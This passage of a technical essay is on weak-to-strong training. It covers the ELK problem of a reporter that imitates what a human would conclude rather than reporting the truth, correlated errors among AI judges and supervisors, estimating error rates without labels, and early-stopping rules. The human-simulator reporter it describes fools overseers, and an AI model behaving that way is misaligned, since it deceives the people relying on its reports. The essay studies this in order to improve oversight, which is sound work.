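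- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

If people label every training case correctly, the simulator and the translator give the same answers in training and have the same loss. The two reporters differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the overseer needs the reporter. If some labels are wrong, training favours the simulator. For example, if people mislabel one case in 100, a perfect simulator matches all 100 labels and a perfect translator matches 99.

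Early stopping helps here if training would reach the translator first and drift towards the simulator later, but the order could also be reversed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster to compute than the translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since a simulator's answers might vary less. But a simulator could use the system's internal state to choose at random among the situations that fit the video, which would make its answers vary without making them more honest. Early stopping has a similar weakness if networks tend to learn simpler functions sooner, because it would favour the simulator in such cases.

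The main reply is that pre-training makes the truth easy to find, which is also the usual explanation for why students outperform their supervisors. Burns and colleagues have several results that support this:

- They trained reward models on the text of the ChatGPT comparisons without showing them which answers people preferred. This extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. Some of the text came from people or stronger models, which may have given the students a little help.
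- They fitted a linear classifier to students' internal activations, using correct labels. It reached an average accuracy of 72% before fine-tuning and 78% after fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the truth easier to read from the activations, though reading it still required correct labels.
- They used AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a vision model whose pre-training involved no labels at all. The student reached 64.2%, a PGR of 0.42. It had never seen the correct classifications during pre-training, so it could not simply have remembered them.

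The main counter-argument is that future models may represent human error very well, as Burns and colleagues warn. Their student models had not trained on the answers of small language models, so they were unlikely to represent those models' mistakes well, and the experiments may make weak-to-strong training look better than it will be. In the extreme case, where the supervisor's answer was part of the question, PGR was near zero, as one would expect.

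The two arguments are compatible, because pre-training can strengthen both representations. When to stop depends on which one the student connects to its output first. We can't tell from experiments with small models as supervisors which comes first when the supervisors are human, and the photo experiments suggest that people's mistakes are easier to learn than you would expect from their number.

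### Whether models make the same mistakes

A student may also share some of its supervisor's mistakes before fine-tuning starts. No stopping time can remove these mistakes, and training on the weak labels reinforces them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how a student's gain depends on its similarity to its supervisor in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their similarity score is zero when two models agree no more often than expected from their accuracies, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were initially less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between supervisor and student. After controlling for those differences, the correlation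 was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

Several studies have found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models when they compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate pairs agreed more often on wrong answers, even after accounting for whether both models came from the same developer.

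Shared mistakes can also follow a simple pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the confusions on these items, the models wrongly answered "contradiction". A student could easily learn this pattern if it didn't already have it.

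The most recent figures are for models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91% to 93% of the test pairs. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five much less accurate open-weight models. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Controlling for question difficulty, as measured by the open-weight models, barely changed the correlation among the frontier models.

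Part of that correlation may come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong on a question, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, and a judge with an 8% error rate is especially sensitive to this. Hossain and colleagues showed that random mistakes in the key hardly affect the correlation among the open-weight models, but those models are wrong about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the best models.

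For weak-to-strong training, the more relevant comparison is between a strong model and a weak one, where the correlation was only 0.07. A much weaker supervisor may therefore share few mistakes with its student before training, so early stopping could keep the student from learning more of them. If a frontier model supervised a slightly better one, the correlation would be closer to 0.56. Shared mistakes would also make it harder to estimate a supervisor's error rate by comparing its answers with those of other models.

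## Estimating a supervisor's error rate without ground truth

The discrepancy principle requires a value for δ, and Bakushinskii's theorem shows that no method using only the data can replace it for every kind of noise. For a weak supervisor, δ depends mostly on the error rate, and the supervisor's labels alone give no information about that rate.

A second labeller adds one thing an overseer can measure, which is how often the two agree. On a yes-or-no question, two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates and $e_{12}$ is the share of questions that both get wrong, their agreement rate is

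$$a_{12} = 1 - e_1 - e_2 + 2e_{12}.$$

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell start from this equation in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. It has three unknowns, so the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the error rates. Two labellers agree 80% of the time if each is wrong on a different 10% of the questions, but also if each is wrong on 40% and they share three quarters of their mistakes. Estimating the error rates therefore requires an assumption about $e_{12}$.

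### Three labellers

The usual assumption is that the labellers err independently, so that $e_{12} = e_1e_2$. Now rescale each agreement rate to $c_{ij} = 2a_{ij} - 1$, which is 0 for two labellers who agree half the time and 1 for two who always agree. The equation then factorises:

$$c_{12} = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

A third labeller gives two more equations of this kind. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels everything to do with labellers 2 and 3:

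$$(1-2e_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 62% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 66%. The rescaled values are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32, so $(1-2e_1)^2$ is 0.36 and labeller 1 is wrong 20% of the time. The same calculation gives 30% for labeller 2 and 10% for labeller 3. An error rate of 80% for labeller 1 would also solve the equation, because reversing everyone's answers leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so we also have to assume that the labellers are mostly better than chance.

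Now let labellers 1 and 2 share some mistakes. Their error rates stay the same, but both are wrong on 10% of the questions instead of the 6% that independence predicts. Their agreement rises from 62% to 70%, and the estimates change:

| | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Estimate if errors are independent | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Estimate if 1 and 2 share mistakes | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

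The two labellers that share mistakes look more accurate than they are, and the independent one looks less accurate than it is. Labeller 3 is the most accurate, but an overseer would now pick labeller 1.

The three agreement rates don't reveal this, because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution. The method produces an impossible answer, a negative error rate for labeller 1, only when the two labellers are both wrong on more than about 17% of the questions. More questions don't fix this either. Going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the estimate for labeller 1 from about 0.02 to about 0.006, but the estimate still converges to 0.11.

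A fourth labeller makes it possible to check the independence assumption. Four labellers give six agreement rates for four unknown error rates, and if their errors are independent, the products $c_{12}c_{34}$, $c_{13}c_{24}$ and $c_{14}c_{23}$ must all be equal. If the products differ, some pairs share more mistakes than others.

This check fails if all the labellers share the same mistakes. Suppose the labellers, however many there are, have all learned a misconception that gives the wrong answer to 15% of the questions, and each departs from it at random 5% of the time. Each labeller is then wrong on 18.5% of the questions. But each pair agrees 90.5% of the time, the same rate as independent labellers with a 5% error rate. The method therefore estimates an error rate of 5%, which is how often the labellers depart from their shared belief.

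### From patient records to language models

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method to estimate how often clinicians made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The method starts with a guess at the correct answers, typically the majority vote. It scores each observer against the guess, revises the guess by giving more weight to the observers who scored well, and repeats. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, point out that this often gets stuck at a local optimum, so a poor first guess can lead to poor estimates.

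Parisi and colleagues also address a source of error in the three-labeller formula. Suppose 10% of programs are unsafe, and three reviewers each catch half of the unsafe ones and wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. Their errors are independent within each group, but across all programs they tend to make mistakes together because they all do worse on the unsafe ones. The formula therefore underestimates each reviewer's error rate, giving 7.3% when the true rate is 9.5%.

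Their solution is to use covariances, which discount the agreement that comes from everyone saying "safe" most of the time. For independent labellers the covariance is

$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2).$$

Here π is a labeller's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true yeses and on true noes. *b* is the share of yeses minus the share of noes. In the example *b* is −0.8, and an overseer who knows this recovers the correct balanced accuracy of 72.5%. An overseer who doesn't know *b* can still rank the reviewers. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) showed how to estimate the accuracies without knowing *b*, again for independent labellers, in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*.

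More recently, programmers have used agreement to assess quick labelling rules, such as searching a news transcript for a politician's name to find interviews. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) solve the three-labeller equations for many triplets of such rules and average the results. The method can keep dependent rules out of the same triplet, but the user has to know which rules depend on each other and specify them.

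Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested the independence assumption on a system that reads web pages and decides, for example, whether the Monongahela is a river. Its designers had tried hard to make its classifiers err independently by giving each a different kind of evidence, but pairs of classifiers were still wrong together roughly nine times as often as independence predicts. The three-labeller formula missed the true error rates by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some of its estimates fell outside the possible range.

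Platanios and colleagues did better by no longer assuming that the classifiers' errors were strictly independent. Many combinations of individual and joint error rates fit the same agreement rates, so they chose the one with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers, the average error in their estimated error rates fell to 0.5 percentage points. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, it was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

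This assumption is weaker, but it can still be wrong. In the example where labellers 1 and 2 agree on 70% of the questions, the wrong estimates of 0.11, 0.24 and 0.19 fit the data with no dependence, so the method would choose them.

Contradictions between answers can reveal some errors without assuming that errors are independent. In a follow-up with the same title, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used the fact that some answers can't both be true. If classifiers call something both a city and a fruit, at least one of them is wrong. An overseer could likewise ask a supervisor each question in two opposite forms. If the answers contradict each other for 20% of the pairs, the supervisor is wrong on at least 10% of all its answers. The true error rate may be higher, because a supervisor can be wrong without contradicting itself.

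### Language models as the other labellers

Hossain and colleagues compared three frontier models with error rates of about 8% and an error correlation of 0.56. Labellers like these would agree about 93.5% of the time, so the three-labeller formula would put their error rate at 3.4%, less than half the true figure.

Adding more models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* calculates that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. A low measured correlation between votes doesn't guarantee that judges make independent errors. Hossain and colleagues simulated a group of judges with a common weakness failing together on up to a fifth of the items. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent, but their majority vote got worse.

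But weak-to-strong training needs the weak supervisor's error rate, which the formula estimates surprisingly well. If the supervisor is wrong 34% of the time, like the small open-weight judges in the same experiment, and the other two labellers are frontier models, the formula gives 33.7%. This uses the correlation of 0.07 between the errors of weak and strong models. The frontier models' shared mistakes make the formula overestimate their accuracy, which slightly raises its estimate of the supervisor's error rate. The few mistakes the supervisor shares with them slightly lower that estimate, and the two effects nearly cancel.

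I don't expect this luck to hold generally. It requires two models that are much better than the supervisor at the task and that give their best answers. If the supervisor is a person, the models must also not have learned that person's mistakes from human writing and human ratings.

### The supervisor's own confidence

If a supervisor attaches a probability to each answer, those probabilities can be used to estimate its error rate, provided they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 90% probability are right 90% of the time. For example, a calibrated supervisor that gives half its answers a 90% probability and the rest 60% should be wrong on 10% of the first half and 40% of the second, or 25% overall. The estimate is too low when the supervisor is confidently wrong. If it labels every wolf a dog with 99% probability, its estimated error rate on wolves is 1%, but its true error rate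 on them is 100%.

Confidence doesn't even reliably show which labels are better. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student on the labels its supervisor was most confident about, the student got 18% of the benefit of ground truth, compared with 12% for randomly chosen labels. Training on labels that two weak supervisors agreed on gave 39%. For the largest Qwen3 student, both methods did slightly worse than random choice.

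### Transition matrices and anchor points

Label-noise researchers often describe a labeller by a transition matrix. *Dual T* (2020) defines the entry $T_{ij}$ as the probability that an item whose true class is *i* gets the label *j*. The overall error rate can be calculated from the matrix and the share of items in each true class.

Noisy labels alone don't determine the matrix. If 70% of the labels for some kind of photo are "deer", perhaps all the photos show deer and the labeller misses 30% of them, or perhaps only 70% show deer and the labeller is always right. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) resolves this by assuming that each class has anchor points, items that certainly belong to it. If an unmistakable deer gets the label "horse" 10% of the time, the probability of mistaking a deer for a horse is 10%.

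Since nobody has marked the anchor points, the usual procedure is to train a model to predict the noisy labels and take the items with the highest predicted probability of each label. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) explains that the estimated error rate is wrong if these items are not true anchors. Suppose the labeller labels 20% of deer as horses and 20% of horses as deer, and the item chosen as the deer anchor has only a 90% chance of being a deer. The probability that it is labelled "deer" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the estimated error rate is 26% instead of 20%.

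When the supervisor is a weak model, the method instead underestimates the error rate, and by a much larger margin. It assumes that errors depend only on the true class, so that a clear photo of a deer is as likely to be mislabeled as an unclear one. But a supervising model always labels the clear photo correctly, so the estimated error rate is about zero, however often the model mislabels harder photos.

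According to *Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), a small set of correctly labelled examples can replace anchor points. This is safer if the examples include hard cases, but it requires the overseer to have some ground truth.

### Disagreement between separately trained students

Another method is to train the same network twice, with different random settings, and measure how often the two copies disagree. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement rate was close to the error rate on several image datasets, even when the networks were wrong on more than half of the images. In principle, the disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

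They again explain this by calibration, this time of the whole collection of networks that different runs would produce. On questions to which 80% of the networks answer yes, two random networks disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If the collection is calibrated, yes is the correct answer to 80% of these questions, so a random network is also wrong 32% of the time.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular because checking calibration on new data requires correct labels. They also found that calibration gets worse as networks disagree more, which is when an overseer would most want to rely on it.

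*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an exact condition that doesn't mention calibration. For a model *f* and a second model *h*,

$$\text{accuracy of } f - \text{agreement} = e_h - 2e_{fh}.$$

This is the two-labeller equation rearranged. Agreement equals accuracy if, whenever *h* is wrong, *f* is wrong too exactly half the time.

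Two students of the same weak supervisor are unlikely to meet this condition. If both have learned to label wolves as dogs, they will agree on every wolf even though both are wrong. Training also pushes them to match the weak labels, so at best they become calibrated to those labels, not the true ones. In that case, their disagreement rate estimates how often a student will differ from the supervisor on new questions, which an overseer can measure directly.

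### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Li and Cai show precisely what is missing. Let *f* be the truth, *g* the supervisor's answers and *s* the answers of a student trained on them, all as numbers. The student's gain is the supervisor's mean squared error minus its own. Expanding the squares gives

$$\|g-f\|^2-\|s-f\|^2 = \|g\|^2-\|s\|^2-2\langle f,\,g-s\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean the average product over all questions. An overseer can compute the first two terms on the right without ground truth. Only the last one involves *f*, so just one number is missing: how strongly the truth correlates with the difference between supervisor and student.

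No amount of unlabelled data supplies that number. In one of their examples, each question has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The truth is either ½*u* + *v* or exactly the opposite:

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Part the student inherits | Truth the student can't represent | Student's error |
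|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 7.25 | 1 | 8.25 |

The student is less accurate than its supervisor in the first case and more accurate in the second. The questions, the weak labels and the student are the same in both cases, so any procedure that doesn't use correct labels must misjudge which of the two is more accurate at least half the time in one of the cases.

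The table also shows why a supervisor's error can differ from the error its student inherits. In the first row, all of the supervisor's error lies in features the student can represent, so the student inherits all of it. In the second, the student filters out 4 of the supervisor's total error of 11.25. In a simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were patterned and 0.70 when they had no preferred direction.

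A few correct labels can supply the missing information. Here *g* − *s* is *v*, and the average of *f* times *v* is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so one correct answer is enough to tell them apart. Real labels are noisier and real gains are smaller, so more correct labels are needed. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. Questions on which the supervisor and student give the same answer contribute nothing to the estimate.

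Choosing between supervisors also requires few correct labels. With *m* supervisors, at most *m* − 1 numbers are missing, however many features the student has. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 correct labels were enough to judge the direction of up to 256 gains at once with 90% reliability when all the gains depended on the same missing number, but about 750 were needed when they depended on unrelated ones.

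These results cover squared error and students that are linear in fixed features, and all the experiments are synthetic. Those limits don't apply to the argument that the labels can't be used to detect an error common to all supervisors, because adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves the labels unchanged.

### The price of a trusted set

The direct way to estimate an error rate is to check some of the labels. If a supervisor is wrong on a share *e* of all questions and an overseer checks *n* of them at random, the standard error of the estimate is

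$$\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

For an error rate of 0.25 and 200 checked labels, the standard error is about 0.03, so the overseer can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 0.19 and 0.31. Halving the standard error takes 800 labels in total, and reducing it to 0.01 takes almost 1,900. The size of the full dataset makes no difference, so 200 labels give the same precision for a million questions as for ten thousand.

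Two hundred correct labels are few by the standards of machine learning, and using them to estimate the supervisor's error rate requires no assumption about how the supervisor errs, unlike the agreement methods. The estimate is rough, and may or may not be good enough to decide when to stop.

Other models can make the estimate from a trusted set more precise. Suppose a helper model is right on 92% of the questions. The overseer first uses it to grade the supervisor on 10,000 questions, which gives a precise but biased estimate. The overseer then grades 200 of these questions properly, measures how far off the helper's grades were on average, and corrects the estimate. The standard error falls from 0.031 to about 0.020, roughly what 450 trusted labels would give without the helper. The correction also accounts for mistakes the helper shares with the supervisor. It requires the 200 trusted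 labels, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges in general.

Trusted labels can also be wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues examined chess moves that their method accepted but the answer key marked as mistakes. About two thirds of these moves led to a forced win, which means many of them were good moves. An overseer who relied on that key would overestimate the error rate.

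### Predicting which labels are right

The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues predict from a supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct. They are meant to show which labels are wrong, which an overall error rate doesn't show. Averaging their predictions would also estimate the error rate on questions without known correct answers, though the paper doesn't do this.

How good would this estimate be? The paper reports a calibration error for each task, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of correct labels. The estimated error rate can't be off by more than that:

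| Task | Calibration error | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.03 | 98% |
| Chess puzzles | 0.02 | 95% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.14 | 95% |
| Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 0.11 | 69% |

For general knowledge and chess, the limit is about equal to the standard error from 200 trusted labels, but it is several times larger for mathematics. The chess result is the easiest to achieve because the predictor was trained on puzzles from the same collection.

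To choose how many labels to keep, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small trusted set from the task itself. If a share *r* of the *n* checked labels above some trust score is wrong, then with 95% confidence the true share is at most

$$r+\sqrt{\frac{\log 20}{2n}}.$$

In the demonstration, the target was an error rate of at most 10% among the kept labels, and the rule kept 16% of all labels. The bound is conservative. Guaranteeing an error rate below 10% takes 150 checked labels, even if all of them are correct. The bound also holds only for a score chosen in advance, so trying many scores and taking the best one requires a correction.

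### Do easy cases represent hard ones?

All of these calculations assume that the trusted questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, but an overseer of a strong model is more likely to have correct answers to the easy questions.

Suppose people can check 60% of the questions, and the supervisor is wrong on 10% of these and on 40% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 22%. A trusted set of checkable questions gives an estimate of 10%, and a larger set only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong number. Without any information about the other questions, the overseer can conclude only that the overall rate lies between 6% and 46%.

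The problem is worse when the supervisor is a person. The questions people can check are largely the ones they get right, so a human supervisor will look nearly perfect on them. The diamond in the vault is an extreme case. The labels are correct whenever the video accurately shows the vault, and the overseer has no way to find the cases where it doesn't.

The trust function used on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, had learned from the easier MATH problems. Almost a third of the labels it kept were wrong, but students trained on them still got about 90% of the benefit of ground truth on a separate competition test. So a method can transfer from easy problems to harder ones well enough to choose training data and still be a poor guide to the error rate.

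*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that an AI judge's error rate depends on what it reads, so a rate measured on one agent's work doesn't generally apply to another's. The paper recommends correcting for a judge's errors only where the trusted examples cover the cases in question, reporting a range elsewhere, and auditing a random sample.

A random sample will include hard questions, and checking them may take a panel of experts, weeks of work or waiting to see what happens, but an overseer doesn't need to check many of them. In the example, the overseer could check 150 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones, then weight each group's error rate by its share of all the questions. The estimate would centre on the correct 22%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

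Rare kinds of question need separate attention because if one question in 200 involves some unusual situation, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. If nobody can check the hard 40% of questions, the range of possible error rates stays 40 percentage points wide.

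## Stopping rules that need no ground truth

An overseer who has estimated the supervisor's error rate can apply the discrepancy principle almost directly. Training stops at the first checkpoint where the student's rate of disagreement with the weak labels has fallen to that estimate.

How good is a student with *d* = *e*? On a yes-or-no question, there are three ways for at least one of the two to be wrong:

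| Supervisor | Student | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | *A* |
| Wrong | Right | *B* |
| Right | Wrong | *C* |

The supervisor is wrong on *A* + *B*, the student is wrong on *A* + *C*, and they disagree on *B* + *C*. It follows that

$$s = e + d - 2B.$$

Suppose *e* and *d* are both 0.3. If the student disagrees with exactly the labels that are wrong, *B* is 0.3 and the student makes no mistakes. If it disagrees only with correct labels, *B* is 0 and the student is wrong on 60% of the questions. A perfect student must have *d* = *e*, but a student with *d* = *e* can have any error rate from 0 to 0.6. (With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong in different ways, and the share of such questions must also come off the right-hand side.)

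Rearranging the equation gives the student's gain over its supervisor, *e* − *s* = 2*B* − *d*. The student is therefore better than its supervisor only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements, and its gain cannot exceed *d*. A student that disagrees with 8% of the labels is at most 8 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor, whatever the error rate. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) also links a student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor, and acknowledges that in classification the kind of disagreement may matter. It matters in this equation because a disagreement adds to the gain when the student is right and subtracts from it otherwise.

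A few correct answers are enough to estimate the missing quantity, *B*. If the student disagrees with 24% of the supervisor's labels and is right in three quarters of those cases, its accuracy is 12 points higher than the supervisor's. Checking 50 randomly chosen disagreements would give an estimate of this gain with a standard error of about 3 points.

### Stopping when disagreement equals the error rate

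The rule does badly on the student from the first example, whose supervisor got 40 of 100 questions wrong. If that student starts by guessing, it copies 20 of the 40 wrong labels and gets 30 of the other 60 questions wrong. Midway through training it copies 22 and gets 6 of the others wrong, which makes it 72% accurate. If both numbers change steadily in between, disagreement reaches 40% when the student copies about 21 wrong labels and gets about 21 of the other questions wrong. Its accuracy is then 58%, slightly below its supervisor's 60%.

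An overseer who put the error rate too low, at 30%, would stop later, at 67% accuracy. Here too, underestimating the error rate does less harm than overestimating it.

When *d* = *e*, *A* and *C* are equal, which means the student has copied as many mistakes as it has made on its own, and its error rate is 2*A*. The rule therefore works only if the student has copied few mistakes by the time training stops.

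Nobody appears to have published a test of this rule in weak-to-strong training. Song, Kim and colleagues (2019) ran the closest test, on image classifiers, in *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* They stopped training when the training error fell to the known share of wrong labels, assuming that the network fits every correct label before any wrong one. They then resumed training on only the labels the network had fitted.

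Song and colleagues were looking for the point where precision equals recall. Precision is the share of correct labels among those the network has fitted, and recall is the share of all correct labels that it has fitted. The two are equal when the number of fitted labels equals the number of correct ones, that is, when *d* = *e*. The rule therefore finds the crossing point even if the assumption about order is false. The assumption affects how high precision and recall are at that point, and if it holds, both are 100%.

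In the tests, up to 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were wrong. At 40%, the two-stage method had a test error 5.1 to 17.0 percentage points lower than other training methods when each wrong label was the next class in the list, and 0.3 to 17.3 points lower when the wrong labels were spread evenly. Some of this gain comes from the second stage rather than the stopping rule. Choosing the stopping point with 1,000 correctly labelled images worked better than using the rule. Song and colleagues suggest stopping slightly earlier than the rule does, but the student in the example above should have stopped later. Whether to stop earlier or later than the rule depends on when the student learns the errors.

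The rule has the right target in one weak-to-strong setting. When weak labels are plentiful, the student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* at some point answers every training example correctly, so *d* equals *e* on the training set. Language models seem to behave differently. For the students of Burns and colleagues, *d* often ended up below *e*, so they copied the weak supervisor's mistakes on at least *e* − *d* of all questions. The rule would have stopped those runs earlier, but we don't know whether the students were any better then than at the end.

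### Label Wave

Another approach is to ignore the labels and watch how much the student's answers change. Label Wave, a rule from Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, works as follows:

1. After each epoch, count the training examples whose predicted label has changed since the previous epoch.
2. Average this count over the last few epochs.
3. Save the model whenever the average reaches a new low.
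4. Stop after a set number of checks without a new low, and keep the last saved model.

The rule comes from an observation about networks trained on partly wrong labels. The number of changed predictions falls while the network learns the main patterns, rises when it starts fitting more of the wrong labels, and falls again as it memorises them. The rise includes changes on correctly labelled examples too. After the turning point, the network could no longer predict more than half of these examples correctly for eight epochs in a row.

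Label Wave resembles quasi-optimality, and both have to ignore the end of the run. This is why Label Wave takes the first minimum instead of the lowest.

Yuan and colleagues tested it on image datasets and one set of news articles, with several network designs and optimisers. The errors were random, dependent on the image or made by people, and affected 10% to 80% of the labels in the artificial cases. These are some of the results:

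| Training labels | Best accuracy during the run | Accuracy at Label Wave's stop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random errors | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% image-dependent errors | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% human errors | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-100, about 40% human errors | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| News articles | 42.6% | 42.1% |
| Clothing1M, photos of clothes | 70.6% | 70.1% |

The gap was below one percentage point in every setting. Differences of a few tenths may not mean much, because in two settings the reported accuracy at the stop was 0.3 to 0.4 points above the reported maximum, which is impossible within a single set of runs.

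Baygorrea and Gomes re-implemented Label Wave on handwritten digits. The rule stopped training at a median of 4 to 6 epochs, while the best stopping point was at 3 to 5. When none or all of the labels were wrong, the stopping point depended on how many checks the rule waited before stopping.

Label Wave has no theoretical guarantee. Yuan and colleagues add that it doesn't apply when few or no labels are wrong, or when strong regularisation prevents the confused middle phase. They point out that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases, but an overseer would still need a way to recognise them.

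Fine-tuning on weak labels often lasts only one or two epochs, so an overseer would have to compare checkpoints within an epoch on a fixed set of questions. This is easy to do but untested.

The second is more fundamental. A supervisor's errors may be consistent enough for the student to learn them without any confusion. In the first example, at least 26 of the 100 answers change between the start and the midpoint. Between the midpoint and the late checkpoint, the student copies 12 more wrong labels and corrects 4 other answers, so at least 16 answers change. If no others do, the number of changed answers falls from one interval to the next and doesn't show where accuracy peaked.

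The results with human errors are the best evidence against this worry, since human mistakes on these images also follow patterns. But those networks learned from scratch over many epochs, and a pretrained student may learn those patterns more smoothly.

### Rules from image reconstruction

Researchers who restore images with untrained networks also have to decide when to stop training without ground truth. In their method, called deep image prior, a randomly initialized network learns to output the damaged picture, which is its only training data. The network reproduces the picture's content before its noise, so the output's quality rises and then falls. The best number of steps varies a lot from picture to picture.

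Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* that the training loss can't be used to tell when image quality peaks. They instead track the variance of the last 100 or so output images and stop training when it reaches its minimum. The idea is that the images change quickly at first, then vary only slightly around the true picture, and finally drift away from it as the network learns the noise.

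Image quality is usually measured in decibels (dB). An image 1 dB worse than the best one in its run has about 26% more squared error, and an image 3 dB worse has about double the squared error. On 1,024 real noisy photographs, the moving-variance rule stopped at images that were on average 0.92 to 0.95 dB worse than the best, depending on the loss function. The gap was below 2 dB for more than 95% of the photographs.

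Under Landweber iteration, however, there is no reason to expect the moving variance to reach a minimum. In each component of the solution, every change is the previous one multiplied by a constant factor below 1, so the variation over a fixed number of steps keeps shrinking. In the two-component example, the moving variance would fall throughout the run and never signal a stop. *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (2025), a survey, describes a theorem in which the moving variance also decreases steadily if the learning rate is small enough. Quasi-optimality avoids this problem because the interval it compares grows during the run. The success of moving variance must therefore depend on features of real training that the linear theory leaves out, such as jitter from larger steps. Label Wave warrants caution for the same reason, since it compares epochs a fixed distance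 apart.

Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) has a firmer basis but requires the noise level. For independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², it estimates the squared error per pixel as

$$\text{mean squared residual} - \sigma^2 + 2\sigma^2 \times \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is how strongly each output pixel responds, on average, to a change in the same pixel of the noisy picture. A network that copies the picture has a residual of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The estimate is then σ², which is indeed the error of the noisy picture. SURE is correct on average over many noisy versions of a picture, but can be far off for any single one.

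Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, start from what would happen with a second noisy copy of the same picture. If the noise in the two copies is independent and averages to zero, the expected squared distance between the output and the second copy is

$$\text{true squared error} + \sigma^2.$$

Since σ² doesn't change during training, the distance is smallest where the true error is smallest, and nobody has to know σ². In practice there is usually only one copy, so Huang and colleagues construct a substitute in one of three ways:

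- For colour pictures, they compare one colour channel of the output with a similar channel of the noisy picture.
- For greyscale pictures, they hide about 2% of the pixels from the network and check its output there.
- For either kind, they create two extra copies with added random noise, train the network on one of them and compare its output with the other.

The average gaps to the best image, in decibels, were:

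| Rule | Photographs, Gaussian noise | Medical scans, Poisson noise |
|---|---|---|
| SURE, given the true noise level | 1.16 | 4.34 |
| Moving variance | 1.07 | 5.38 |
| Colour channels | 0.17 | – |
| Hidden pixels | – | 2.24 |
| Added noise | 0.18 | 0.84 |

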